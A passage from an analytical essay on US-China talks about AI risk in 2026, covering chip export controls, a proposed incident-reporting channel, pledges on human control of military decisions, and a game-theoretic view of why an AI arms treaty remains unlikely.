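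If China joined, enforcement against other countries could become easier. A Malaysian data-centre company that lost access to Nvidia's chips for breaking the rules could not buy from Huawei instead. The United States would have less reason to tire of enforcing a restriction that its main competitor was also enforcing. The Soviet Union and the United States both supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar reason, since neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

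But each power could also gain an ally by quietly supplying it with chips, and each would suspect the other of doing so. Belfield expected large chip importers outside the agreement, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to object to it as critics object to the nuclear treaty. Those critics say the treaty unfairly divides countries into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. Belfield also acknowledged that the agreement would encourage smuggling.

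### What have American and Chinese officials agreed?

By late November 2026, the two governments had agreed to discuss the dangers of AI but had not agreed to limit its development. Their talks reflect both fears.

In 2024, an American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss AI risks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The export controls gave them some reason to think so. But that November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

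The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. According to the Los Angeles Times, that changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. This is the clearest sign that fear of the technology itself can bring the rivals together. But the alarm was only a few weeks old, and Beijing could also have been frightened because the model was American.

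Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first formal AI dialogue took place in September, within the two countries' trade negotiations. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led it. This gives the talks senior attention, but it also puts AI safety alongside tariffs and farm exports. Officials had already traded away the H20 restriction during a dispute over rare earths, and they could do the same with an AI commitment.

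Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

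The incident channel was not yet operating when the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. The channel could be useful even without limits on AI. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, Washington would want to persuade Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But Beijing would have to rely on Washington's word, because the channel does not include inspections.

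The Shenzhen meeting did not settle these questions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement in principle to explore a system for reporting incidents, though what the system would cover and how it would work are still unclear. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called for more coordination on safety and for keeping AI under human control, but did not mention the new American rule on renting chips abroad.

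Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions. The agreement went further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it did not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government explained which decisions it covered or how anyone would check compliance. As Bessent described it, a commander who approves an AI system's recommendation in two seconds would formally meet the requirement.

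Trump went further at a press conference on 20 November, saying that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). At the same event he said, "Whoever wins SI wins", where "SI" is short for "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). If he believes both that AI needs joint limits and that the winner takes everything, he has reason to sign an agreement and then cheat on it.

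The two governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place or what it produced. Nothing they had announced by then would have required either government to give up a training run, a chip or a customer, so the talks had not yet tested whether either would keep a promise to do so.

Kyle Chan of Brookings told Agence France-Presse that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thought Trump's confidence that America was ahead had made him more willing to talk. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the same confidence would make Trump less willing to sign a treaty. If winning is worth 1.5 and the United States believes it has an 80% chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, it will sign only if it sees at least a 17% chance of catastrophe or if China offers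 it better than equal terms.
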